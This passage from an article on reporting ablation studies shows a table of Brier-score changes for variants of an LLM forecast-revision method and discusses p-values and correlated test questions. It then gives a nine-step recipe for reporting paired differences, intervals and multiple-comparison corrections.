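| Version | Change in Brier score from the original forecasts | p-value for the comparison with the full method |
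|---|---|---|
| Full method | −9.32% | |
| Without the forecaster's reasoning | −2.67% | 0.0002 |
| Without training for consistency | −9.69% | 0.70 |
| Without related questions | −8.88% | 0.78 |
| An untrained GPT-5.1 as the revising model | −5.83% | 0.17 |

Removing the reasoning clearly made forecasts less accurate. The consistency training had no detectable effect on accuracy, but violations of rules such as probabilities adding up to 1 fell by 86% with it, compared with 52% without it. A reader who saw only the accuracy results might have removed the part that contributed most to reducing these violations, which was the study's other goal.

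The last row shows that a fairly large difference can still have a large p-value. Using GPT-5.1 removed more than a third of the improvement in accuracy, but the differences varied so much between questions that chance remains a plausible explanation.

The p-values may still be somewhat too small. The test set includes versions of the same question with different resolution dates, such as a price on two different days. Yuan and colleagues kept each question together with the related questions they had generated from it, but they don't describe doing the same for versions with different dates. If results for those versions are correlated, the 1,587 questions provide less information than 1,587 independent questions would. This probably doesn't threaten the result with p = 0.0002 but matters more for results near 0.05.

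### A reporting recipe

For a one-at-a-time ablation on a small number of problems, a useful report would follow these steps.

1. Before the final runs, choose the variants, the error measure and the smallest difference that would matter in practice.
2. Estimate how much differences vary between problems, and use this to choose the number of problems. Add problems before adding prefixes.
3. Keep close relatives of the development problems out of the test set. If several models produce the traces, use enough problems for each model to analyze them separately.
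4. Publish the error of every method on every problem. Seven methods on six puzzles need a table of only 42 numbers.
5. For each variant, give the average paired difference, its 95% interval and the number of problems on which the variant did worse.
6. Name the statistical test and the correction for multiple comparisons. With fewer than eight problems, say that a sign-flip test of six variants can't pass a Bonferroni correction.
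7. Compare two variants directly before claiming that one part matters more than another.
8. Repeat the random steps, such as sampling the traces, on at least one problem, and report this variation separately from the variation between problems.
9. Call a part unnecessary only if the whole interval lies within the range chosen in step 1.

An entry for the second invented set would fit on one line: "average difference 0.02, 95% interval −0.04 to 0.08, worse on 3 of 6 puzzles, exact p = 0.47 before correction."
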